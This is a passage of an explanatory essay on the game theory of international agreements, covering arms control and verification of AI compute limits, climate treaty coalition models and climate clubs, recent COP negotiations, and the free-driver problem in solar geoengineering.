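A state may also abandon restraint because it fears its rival, even if it does not want dominance. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that many things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

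Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI can make these hard to tell apart. A system that finds flaws in software can help a state repair its own networks or break into its rival's.

Whether a state can commit to restraint also depends on how badly a rival's breach would hurt it. A state that could survive a breach can wait to see what its rival does. Jervis's example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

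If striking first brings a large enough advantage, no peaceful deal is stable. For example, two states, A and B, might be dividing something worth 1, with war costing each of them 0.1 and whoever attacks first winning with probability 0.65. Each must receive at least 0.55 to refrain from attacking, but those shares add up to 1.1. Fearon doubted that leaders often reason this way, even in 1914. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

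### How arms agreements have failed

A state's incentive to accept restraint can change over time. When the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia were left without a bilateral limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but according to a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. A limit that binds Russia but not China is worth less to the United States as China's arsenal grows.

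States may also be unable to observe each other's actions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme for many years.

Third, as Jervis observed, leaders cannot bind their successors. In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but a new American president withdrew from the deal in 2018. New governments have also withdrawn from climate treaties.

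These problems can reinforce each other. If B in the example above has a 10% chance each period of getting a new government that ends the agreement, and A would notice in time to avoid being exploited, keeping the promise is worth about 12.1 to A instead of 15. The highest q at which A will keep it falls from 0.3 to about 0.16.

### What the remedies change

If q is 0.4, cheating is worth 17 and keeping the promise 15, so a remedy has to close a gap of 2.

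Inspection can lower q by exposing a cheat before it has built a decisive lead. Halving q to 0.2 would reduce the value of cheating to 13. Inspection also shortens the time a cheat can collect T. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models this delay as a detection lag. For the payoffs above, with no chance of dominance and a discount rate of 10% a year, the paper's condition implies that a promise can hold even if a breach would stay hidden for almost seven years. Inspectors have much less time when a few months of secret work could bring a permanent lead.

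Inspection fails if cheating is easy to hide, and a state may refuse it to protect legitimate secrets. Jervis added that even perfect inspection cannot rule out that a state will develop aggressive intentions later.

Small reciprocal steps limit what either side can gain from a single breach. If A and B each destroy a tenth of their missiles at a time, a state that cheats gains only a small advantage before the other stops. Powell's analysis suggests this approach can fail when states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. A series of small concessions can keep the peace as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. But if one concession includes a vital mountain pass, the balance shifts sharply, and the declining state may fight rather than give up the pass. AI could cause a similar shift if systems became able to do most AI research themselves.

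Conditional commitments make A's restraint depend on B's. For example, A could pass a law that limits its AI projects but lapses if inspectors report a breach by B. Such a law reduces A's loss if only A shows restraint, and makes it harder for A's government to overlook a breach. But A still has to learn of the breach, and the law may lapse too late if B has already won dominance.

A state can also try to show that it intends to keep its promises, but words alone are what game theorists call cheap talk. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but German leaders largely dismissed the warnings as bluff. Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November 2026 that a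 nuclear war must never be fought. Their statement did not require any of them to give up weapons.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has studied costly signals of intent, gestures that a trustworthy state would make but a hostile one would not. A common example is Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops.

The signal must be a greater sacrifice for a state planning to cheat than for an honest one. A simple entry fee would not work in the example, because the cheat would be willing to pay more than the honest state. Compared with mutual defection, which is worth 5, the cheat gains 12 from the agreement and the honest state gains 10. Giving up something useful mainly for cheating, such as spare missile factories, is more convincing. But a larger gesture leaves a state more exposed if it has misjudged its rival.

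A state could instead post a bond, meaning money or other assets it loses if it breaks its promise. A bond worth 2 would close the gap if the state lost it immediately. If the loss came one period later, and only when the bid for dominance had failed, it would need to be worth about 4.2. Both sides must also trust whoever holds the bond not to keep it unfairly or return it under pressure.

A third-party guarantee makes dominance less rewarding. If an outside power protected the victim well enough to reduce the value of dominance from 6 to 4 per period, restraint would hold up to q = 0.5. But the guarantor may not keep its promise either. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory and received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia later invaded it. When the two rivals are the world's strongest states, there may be no outsider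 strong enough to restrain the winner.

### What inspectors could see in an AI agreement

Training the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that states use their declared chips as they say they do and checking that they have no undeclared projects.

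At declared sites, inspectors could use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure properties such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three until the technology improves considerably. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

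Some physical checks are simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years. The START nuclear treaty is a precedent for this kind of monitoring.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection becomes more difficult as data centres get smaller. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

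| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | How easily inspectors could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide, but concealment remains possible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable by its unusually large cooling equipment, unless deliberately hidden |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Difficult, since hospitals and hotels use similar cooling equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign; it fits in a 12-metre container |

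The 10 MW boundary is based on a single analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would still be unaccounted for after further tracing.

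New chips would be easier to control. Only a few companies can make them, so inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. If this worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on large data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites evidence that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two models from 2024, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would probably also need larger tests, which are easier to detect.

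For now, the need for large data centres helps keep q (the chance that cheating brings dominance) low. As algorithms improve, a smaller hidden site could be enough to gain a dangerous lead, so q could rise even if inspectors remained just as good at their job. Uncertainty about a rival's hidden progress can also affect how fast a state chooses to race.

Inspectors also need governments that will act on suspicion. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power.

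### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

A threat to end cooperation forever has a similar weakness. In the running example, permanent mutual defection after a breach is worth 5 to each state, while returning to restraint is worth 15, so both gain by forgiving the breach. If A expects forgiveness, the threat no longer deters it, because cheating once and then resuming cooperation is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, more than the 15 from continued restraint.

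Subgame perfection requires only that neither state can ever gain by changing its strategy alone, so it does not rule out both states agreeing to cancel a punishment and start again. An agreement is renegotiation-proof if the two states would never both prefer to do this.

One way to achieve this is to make the punishment benefit the victim. A state that cheats must restrain itself alone for one period, receiving 0 while the victim receives 5, before both return to mutual restraint. The victim insists on this punishment because doing so gives it 17, while forgiving gives it 15. The cheating state accepts because the punishment leaves it with 12, while the collapse of the agreement would leave it with only 5. If there is no chance of dominance, cheating is worth 5 + 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.6, slightly less than the 15 from keeping the promise.

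But such a mild punishment deters cheating only when the chance of a lasting lead is small. With a one-period penance, restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.03. A four-period penance raises the limit to about 0.27, still below the limit of 0.3 when both states are certain never to forgive. With a five-period penance, the state that cheated would rather let the agreement collapse than serve it.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

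States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. In Fearon's 1998 model, two states choose between two possible treaties. Both would rather have either treaty than none, but each prefers a different one. Each holds out for the treaty it prefers, and both lose the benefits of cooperation until one gives in.

States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a treaty, but they also have more to gain by holding out for the better one, since they value its benefits in later years more highly. Waiting also seems less costly to them. In Fearon's equilibria with delay, the average wait is

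**D / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)],**

where D is the difference in yearly value between the two treaties, r is the discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement. With D = 1, both costs equal to 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2%, it is five years.

The result is less certain if the states can propose compromises. Standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement when each state knows the other's interests, but long delays can return when the states lack this knowledge, because a state can hold out to show that it needs better terms.

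Fearon warned that the historical record may make cheating look like a smaller obstacle than it is. States that expect a treaty to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so researchers tend to study negotiations where enforcement seemed possible. The disputes they see there are mostly about terms.

The end of New START may involve hard bargaining as well as changed incentives, since the United States gave up an interim limit while seeking a treaty that included China. In late September 2026, the Kremlin was still waiting for talks on a replacement to begin and expected them to take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

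## Climate agreements and their limits

A climate treaty has to work among almost 200 countries, any of which may free ride, while a nuclear treaty may need only two signatures. Economists have therefore concentrated on how many countries would want to join a climate treaty, a question that comes before whether members will keep their promises.

### Who would join

The usual model works like Carraro and Marchiori's: countries decide separately whether to join, and members then choose their cuts together to maximise their combined payoff. In the standard version, which Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, takes as his starting point, country i's payoff is

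**πᵢ = bQ − (c/2)qᵢ²,**

where qᵢ is the country's own cut in emissions, Q is the total cut by all countries, b is what each country gains from one more unit of Q, and c determines how quickly cuts become expensive.

A country acting alone gains b from each further unit of emissions it cuts, at a marginal cost of cqᵢ, where qᵢ is the amount it has cut so far, so it stops at b/c. Each member of a coalition of k countries counts the benefit to all k, so it cuts kb/c. If all n countries joined, each would cut nb/c, which is best for the world as a whole. With ten countries and b = c = 1, each would cut 1 unit if acting alone and 10 units if all joined.

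| Members | Total cut | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

When all ten are members, each gets 50, but a country that left would get 81.5 as the only outsider. A member of a four-country treaty would get 15.5 instead of 14 by leaving. With three members, leaving brings 11.5, exactly what staying does, so three is the largest stable coalition. In general, a country that leaves a coalition of k gains

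**(b²/2c)(k − 1)(k − 3),**

which is positive whenever k is above three.

The parameters b and c change the size of this gain but not the point at which it becomes positive. More severe climate damage or cheaper technology would lead every country to cut more, but neither would enlarge the treaty. The number of countries does not affect the treaty's size either. With 200 countries, a three-member treaty raises the total cut from 200 units to 206, while the best total would be 40,000.

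Other versions of the model give similar numbers. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founding papers of the 1990s typically found agreements with two or three members, and that a later paper found at most four members when costs and damages are both quadratic.

### Small or shallow

Real environmental treaties are much larger. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that they have 25 members on average, and that economists have called the mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements".

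Barrett argues that large treaties exist mostly where they achieve little. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to at least 200, depending on the problem.

In a simple model, a climate treaty can keep many members only when universal cooperation would bring each country relatively little. Suppose each of 200 countries either makes a fixed cut in emissions or makes none, and each cut is worth 1 to every country. If a cut costs the country making it 3.5, a treaty needs four members before cutting benefits them. A treaty of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would stop cutting. Each member gains 0.5, whereas universal cooperation would bring each country 196.5. If a cut instead costs 179.5, a treaty needs 180 members and is stable for the same reason.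 Each member again gains 0.5, but universal cooperation would bring each country only 20.5.

A treaty can also attract members by requiring smaller cuts. In the ten-country example, full membership is unstable if each member must cut 10 units. If the treaty requires only 35% of the jointly best cut, each of the ten members cuts 3.5 units and gets about 28.9, and a member that left would get slightly less. The total cut is 35 units, more than twice the total under the ambitious three-member treaty. However many countries join, though, the cuts required by a treaty of this kind must stay below four times what members would make alone. With 200 countries, the jointly best cut is 200 times what each would make alone.

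Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation, in which large treaties can form because they fix emissions but not investment in clean energy. In his model, a country that has invested a lot will have to make deeper emissions cuts at the next negotiation, so countries invest less when the current treaty is about to expire. This is normally a drawback, but it can deter free riding. If an expected member stays out, the others sign a short treaty and wait for it to return, and the resulting fall in investment hurts the free rider too. A treaty that also fixed investment would remove this threat, so only a few countries would join.

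On this view, leaving investment out of the Kyoto Protocol was not necessarily a mistake. But the argument depends on everyone expecting the absent country to return, and the same model also has equilibria with small coalitions.

### Paying countries to join, and making them pay to leave

The countries in these examples are identical, so none has a reason to pay another. Suppose instead that country A gains 3 from each unit of emissions cuts, ten other countries gain nothing, and c is still 1. If each country acts alone, A cuts 3 units and the others cut none. If another country also cut 3 units, it would cost that country 4.5 and A would gain 9, so A can gain by paying all ten to cut.

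Free riding returns when several countries have to share the cost. If three countries like A formed a coalition and paid the ten others to make the jointly best cuts, each payer would get a payoff of 175.5. A payer that left would get 220.5, because the other two would go on paying. A coalition of two payers would therefore be stable, but one of three would not. Rich countries arguing over who should finance poorer countries' cuts face much the same problem.

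Without payments, differences between countries help less. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) studied two types of country that differ in how much pollution harms them, and found that this difference did not enlarge the stable coalition. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, cites work in which differences in both costs and benefits allow larger and more useful treaties. But Grabisch and colleagues describe another result in which the large coalitions consist partly of countries that contribute little, so membership rises much more than the total cut.

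Grabisch and colleagues also model how a treaty grows. Countries join or leave one at a time, and each is more likely to move the more it gains by doing so. The model is a Markov process, meaning that the chance of each move depends only on who is in the coalition now. In their example, pollution harms three of the four countries. When leaving is free, the process always ends with two of those three as members. Total emissions fall from 15.7 to 14.4, whereas a treaty among all four would cut them to 11.3.

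If leaving lowers a country's payoff by at least 1.42, perhaps through lost reputation, nobody leaves and a four-member treaty becomes possible. But it forms only when the unharmed country happens to go first, which is 19% of the time. Otherwise the treaty still stops at two members, because the penalty for leaving keeps members in without attracting new ones. Grabisch and colleagues argue that countries which look ahead should prefer the path to full membership, since they can divide the gains so that nobody loses. The unharmed country would need compensation, because its payoff is 3.1 in the full coalition and 4.5 alone.

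Actual exit costs for a powerful state look small. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires a year's notice and imposes no penalty.

### If there is a cliff

In the standard model, each extra tonne of carbon does a little more harm. Warming might also cross a threshold that triggers a large, rapid change, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Barrett adds this to the model by subtracting a loss X from every country's payoff if countries' total emissions cut falls short of a threshold Q̄.

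If n countries share the required cut equally, each cuts Q̄/n. A country that slipped back to its selfish level, b/c, would save money but bring on the catastrophe. Comparing the two payoffs, it stays in line if

**X ≥ (c/2)(Q̄/n − b/c)².**

With ten countries, b = c = 1 and a threshold of 120, each country must cut 12 units, and avoiding the catastrophe is a Nash equilibrium if the loss it would cause, X, is at least 60.5. Ignoring the catastrophe is also an equilibrium, since no country could reach the threshold alone at a reasonable cost. The countries are therefore in a stag hunt, and a treaty can get them to the better equilibrium by specifying how much each must cut. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement", because any country that cut less than its share would trigger the catastrophe.

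If X is between 2 and 60.5, the countries as a group would still prefer to avoid the catastrophe, but each would gain by cutting its emissions less than agreed. The threshold then does little to sustain cooperation, and the treaty again has few members or requires only small cuts.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't change this result for governments that care only about the average loss, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies changes it a great deal. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one country's extra cut changes the chance of catastrophe only slightly, and there is no longer a point at which cutting less becomes disastrous. Each country then weighs a small reduction in risk against the full cost of its cut, so countries go back to free riding.

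Barrett discusses an exception raised by the economist Martin Weitzman. If the probability of a loss falls slowly enough as the loss gets larger, and losses have no upper limit, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett notes that each country should then go onto a war footing over climate change even if no other country did. He avoids this result by assuming that harm to welfare rises in proportion to the loss. Governments have not behaved as if they faced infinite expected losses, which suggests that Barrett's assumption describes them better, though not that it is a good guide to policy.

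### What people did in the laboratory

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a threshold game in 2008. Six students each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds, without talking to each other. If the fund reached €120, the students kept the money they had not contributed. Otherwise, each student lost all of it with a known probability. When that probability was 90%, five of ten groups reached the target. One of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%, where a student could expect to earn more by contributing nothing than by giving €20 to protect the other €20.

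Barrett thinks the failures at a 90% risk of loss are weak evidence about treaties, because the players could not make one. If all six had signed an agreement to pay €20 each and one then withdrew, the other five could cut their total contribution to €84, leaving the one who withdrew to pay the remaining €36. That player would rather pay €36 than face a 90% chance of losing €40, but would end with €4 instead of €20, so nobody would want to withdraw.

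This depends on five countries being willing to pay less and wait for the sixth to give in as the catastrophe approaches. Barrett justifies this assumption with the legal principle that states keep the treaties they sign, but the threat looks easier to carry out in a model where everyone knows exactly how much each player can afford.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg then let people communicate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups facing a known threshold were almost sure to avoid it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. Their next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), varied how uncertain the threshold's location was. In it, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1 to contribute to the common good.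 Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05, but everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Players first announced how much they planned to give, but these pledges were not binding.

The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version, but the range of possible values differed. If the range is W chips wide, each extra chip within it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer, plus the €0.05. Buying an expensive chip, which costs €1, therefore pays only if W is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. A chip returns €1.55 to its buyer when W is 10, but only €0.80 when W is 20, although it is still worth €8 to the group.

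| Possible threshold | Results for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four removed all risk; the other six had at least a 30% chance of escape | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk, by 7% | 18% |

Success collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, where the theory predicted it would. Players in every version came from the same university and made their pledges in the same way, yet almost all kept them in one version and few did in another (last column). Broken climate pledges therefore do not show that the governments concerned were unusually dishonest.

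The climate's tipping point is far more uncertain than the threshold in most of these versions of the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that polar ice sheets tipped in the past somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Better science could narrow such a range, and they see some hope in early warning signals. But the experiment suggests that halving the uncertainty may achieve nothing if the range is still too wide, and a warning may come too late for anything except adaptation or deliberate cooling of the planet.

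In *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement* (2016), Barrett concluded that states generally struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but coordinate fairly easily. He advises looking for actions that each state will want to take once enough others do. Agreeing on a temperature target does not by itself create that incentive. The 2°C limit is precise because negotiators chose a number, and exceeding it by a tenth of a degree need not trigger anything.

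### Starting from little cooperation

*Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) models a threshold game like Milinski's in which the cost of cooperating and the level of risk change with players' behaviour. Defection raises both, and a higher risk also raises the cost of cooperating.

In the main example, groups of eight need five cooperators to protect everyone's holdings, so a cooperator makes a difference only if exactly four of the other seven cooperate. The chance of this is about 27% when half the population cooperates, but only about 0.3% when a tenth does, which is too low to justify even the lowest cost of cooperating. Universal defection, with danger and cost both at their highest, is therefore always stable. Better outcomes can also be stable, and the outcome a population reaches depends on where it starts.

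Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar barrier in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, for protection that needs a minimum number of participants to work, such as a network for detecting epidemics. More effective protection does not help the first participant, who cannot activate it alone.

These models describe large populations in which people copy whatever has worked well. Governments can instead agree that a treaty will take effect only once enough of them have ratified it, so that none has to go first. The Paris Agreement had such a rule. The effect of cooperation on cost seems more relevant, because early buyers of solar panels and batteries helped make them cheap for everyone else.

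### Climate clubs

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threat of environmental damage is too uncertain to make states cooperate, states need to create their own penalties. Their example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff penalizes countries for staying out, so it need not match the carbon in each product. A tariff based on carbon content would be complicated to calculate and would give outsiders too little reason to join.

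Nordhaus simulated a climate club in a model with 15 regions. Members adopt a target carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. Without the tariff, the club collapsed. With a target price of $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $100 per tonne, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff.

The ten-country example has the same pattern. When all ten countries make the jointly best cuts, a country that leaves gains 31.5, so the tariff has to reduce its payoff by at least that much. If the club requires only half those cuts, a country that leaves gains only 3.5. Trade penalties are therefore effective at turning a shallow treaty into a moderately deep one, but much less effective at supporting the cuts that would be best for everyone.

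One objection to the club is that outsiders might retaliate, a possibility Nordhaus left out of his simulations. If joining would cost an outsider 4 and the tariff would cost it 5, it joins. The club might gain 1 from each outsider it taxes, because a large buyer can push down the prices that foreign sellers receive. But if the outsider can respond with tariffs that cost the club 3, the club loses 2 overall by imposing its tariff, so its threat is no longer credible.

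If the club gains from punishing outsiders, its tariff is a credible threat, but members may come to value the revenue and the protection of their own industries, and may be slow to admit the countries that pay it. A new club also starts as a small market, so its tariff puts little pressure on outsiders. If it buys only a tenth of an outsider's exports, a 5% tariff amounts to 0.5% of the total value of those exports. The earlier experiments with linked games also suggest that frequent use of a trade threat can destroy more cooperation than the threat protects.

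### Europe's border charge

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism resembles a climate club but gives countries a much weaker incentive. Since January 2026, it has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The charge is based on the EU's carbon price, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034 as it phases out free emission permits for its own producers.

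The EU's carbon border charge is mainly meant to stop factories from moving abroad to escape European carbon prices. Suppose a country sells the EU goods worth $100 billion a year, including $2 billion of steel on which the charge comes to 10%. It would pay $0.2 billion, while a 3% club tariff on all its exports to the EU would cost it $3 billion. The country could also avoid much of the carbon charge without reducing its emissions, by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

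A government does have one good reason to respond, because by taxing carbon at home it collects money that would otherwise go to the EU. This can encourage carbon pricing in the industries concerned, but it does not require a national target or punish a country for leaving the Paris Agreement.

Even this limited measure has caused considerable resentment. At COP31, the UN climate conference of November 2026, many developing countries objected to the measure's effects on them, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation. A tariff on all their exports would presumably cause more resentment.

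### Simulated negotiations

Nordhaus had to assume how countries would behave. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) presents RICE-N, a simulator in which AI agents learn how to behave by trial and error. Each agent runs a region of the world economy and decides, about every five simulated years, how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and which tariffs to impose. Before each round of decisions, the regions negotiate under whatever rules the researcher wants to test. Zhang and colleagues invited outside teams to compete in designing such rules.

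This avoids several simplifications in the coalition models. The regions differ, they deal with each other repeatedly, and warming damages their economies as it builds up. However, the basic version assumes that regions keep their agreements. If a region accepts a minimum cut of 20%, the software removes every lower choice, so the region cannot cheat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and suggest an alternative in which regions observe breaches and learn to punish them. Results with binding agreements can show which treaties regions would accept, but not whether they would keep them. The regions in the public version are also fictitious, so it cannot forecast what any actual country would do.

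### Where cooperation stands

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. That month, its president also ordered it to withdraw from the 1992 UN convention on which the agreement is based. It had already stayed away from COP30 in Brazil in 2025. According to the University of Sheffield's *COP30 in Belém*, this meant the talks lacked a country that had the money to help and was responsible for a large share of historical emissions.

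Almost every other country is still a member of the Paris Agreement, under which each sets its own target. WRI, a research institute, notes that many now have targets for 2030, 2035 and net-zero emissions. According to E3G's *COP30*, the pledges are improving but remain far from what would limit warming to 1.5°C. In late 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the pledges would lead to 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming if countries carried them out in full, and that existing policies would lead to 2.8°C. A year later, Øvrebø's *Dette skjedde på COP31* (2026) reported that the 1.5°C goal was out of reach and that experts saw a growing gap between targets and action.

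Negotiations have also become harder. Countries at COP30 could not agree on a plan for leaving fossil fuels and settled for "roadmaps" outside the UN process, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. Its *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that negotiators in June 2026 could not agree on how to increase emissions cuts, and that many diplomats complained of weakened trust.

COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November, two days late, without its main political agreement. More than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm an earlier promise to move away from fossil fuels, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers opposed stronger language. allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports that the final draft did not mention fossil fuels and that the EU, the United Kingdom, Panama and others rejected it. The draft also promoted carbon capture, according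 to Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026).

Who was to blame is disputed. Chatterjee and Kung hold the EU largely responsible, since many developing countries were willing to accept the draft despite its weakness on finance. Some campaigners thought no agreement was better than a bad one.

The conference reached agreement on 36 other items. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* lists climate finance and adaptation among them. But Chatterjee and Kung report that the programme for increasing emissions cuts was among the items on which countries could not agree.

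### How well the models fit

The Paris Agreement looks like the shallow treaty in Barrett's theory. Nearly every country has joined because each member decides how much to do. The models also explain progress outside the negotiations. As solar power and batteries get cheaper, c falls, so each country's selfish cut, b/c, rises without any treaty. After COP31, the American environmental group NRDC similarly contrasted the failed talks with the advance of clean energy, which it attributed to economics, security and health.

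The deadlock in Antalya is harder to explain with a coalition model, in which willing countries can go ahead without the others. UN climate talks work by consensus, so any determined group can block a decision. The EU may therefore prefer to reject a text that Saudi Arabia would accept, especially if the EU hopes to get better terms the following year. The deadlock is closer to Fearon's model, in which states hold out for the treaty they prefer.

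The standard payoff function also leaves out oil exporters' lost sales. It gives every country a benefit, b, from every other country's cuts. Saudi Arabia suffers from warming too, but it loses sales when other countries burn less oil, so its b may well be negative. No exit penalty or promise of reciprocity would make a country with a negative b want a strong treaty, though a large enough payment might.

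The United States is the hardest case for these models to explain. It joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Over those ten years, control of its government alternated between parties, but its exposure to climate damage and the cost of cutting its emissions did not fluctuate in the same way. A model with one fixed b and one fixed c for each country can explain why the United States might stay in or stay out, but not why it repeatedly switches.

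## Solar geoengineering as a remedy that creates a second risk

If treaties fail to cut emissions enough, a government could try to cool the planet directly. Solar geoengineering reflects a little sunlight back into space. In the most discussed version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms reflective particles. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. Mount Pinatubo's eruption in 1991 cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C for a year or two.

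Solar geoengineering looks cheap. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, cites a rough estimate of $8 billion a year to offset the warming expected this century. A determined country with a medium-sized economy could pay that alone. The cooling would also begin almost at once, whereas much of the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries even if all emissions stopped.

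But solar geoengineering can shift rainfall from one region to another. *The Tuvalu Syndrome* (Millard-Ball, 2011) cites a simulation in which brightening clouds over the ocean increased rainfall in India and sub-Saharan Africa but cut it by over half in parts of the Amazon basin. Sulphur particles may also thin the ozone layer, and they do not reduce ocean acidity. A government whose harvest failed might blame the spraying and retaliate, whether or not it was the cause.

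The particles also fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so the spraying must continue for as long as the greenhouse gases remain. If it stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly. A war that grounded the aircraft would therefore also cause a climate shock, which makes the two disasters more likely to happen together.

### The free driver

Weitzman pointed out that geoengineering has nearly the opposite problem to the free riding that holds back emission cuts. When cooling costs almost nothing, the state that wants the most of it, which Weitzman calls the free driver, sets the level for everyone.

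Suppose state A wants 0.2°C of cooling, B wants 0.6°C and C wants 1°C. Each state loses 10 for every tenth of a degree of cooling above or below the amount it wants. Each tenth of a degree costs 4 to produce.

| Cooling, all paid for by C | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss, including cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 100 | 180 |
| 0.6°C | 40 | 0 | 64 | 104 |
| 1°C | 80 | 40 | 40 | 160 |

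C gains 10 and pays 4 for each further tenth of a degree until cooling reaches 1°C, so it stops there. A and B contribute nothing and cannot reverse the extra cooling. The three states' combined payoff would be highest at 0.6°C. Free driving still produces a higher total than no cooling, but A's loss is four times what it would have been if nobody had acted.

If the cost of a tenth of a degree rises from 4 to 20, which makes cooling more like an emission cut, no state acts, because the most any of them can gain is 10. Yet each of the first two tenths would be worth 30 to the three states together. In this example, the world gets too much cooling when a tenth of a degree costs less than 10 and too little when it costs more.

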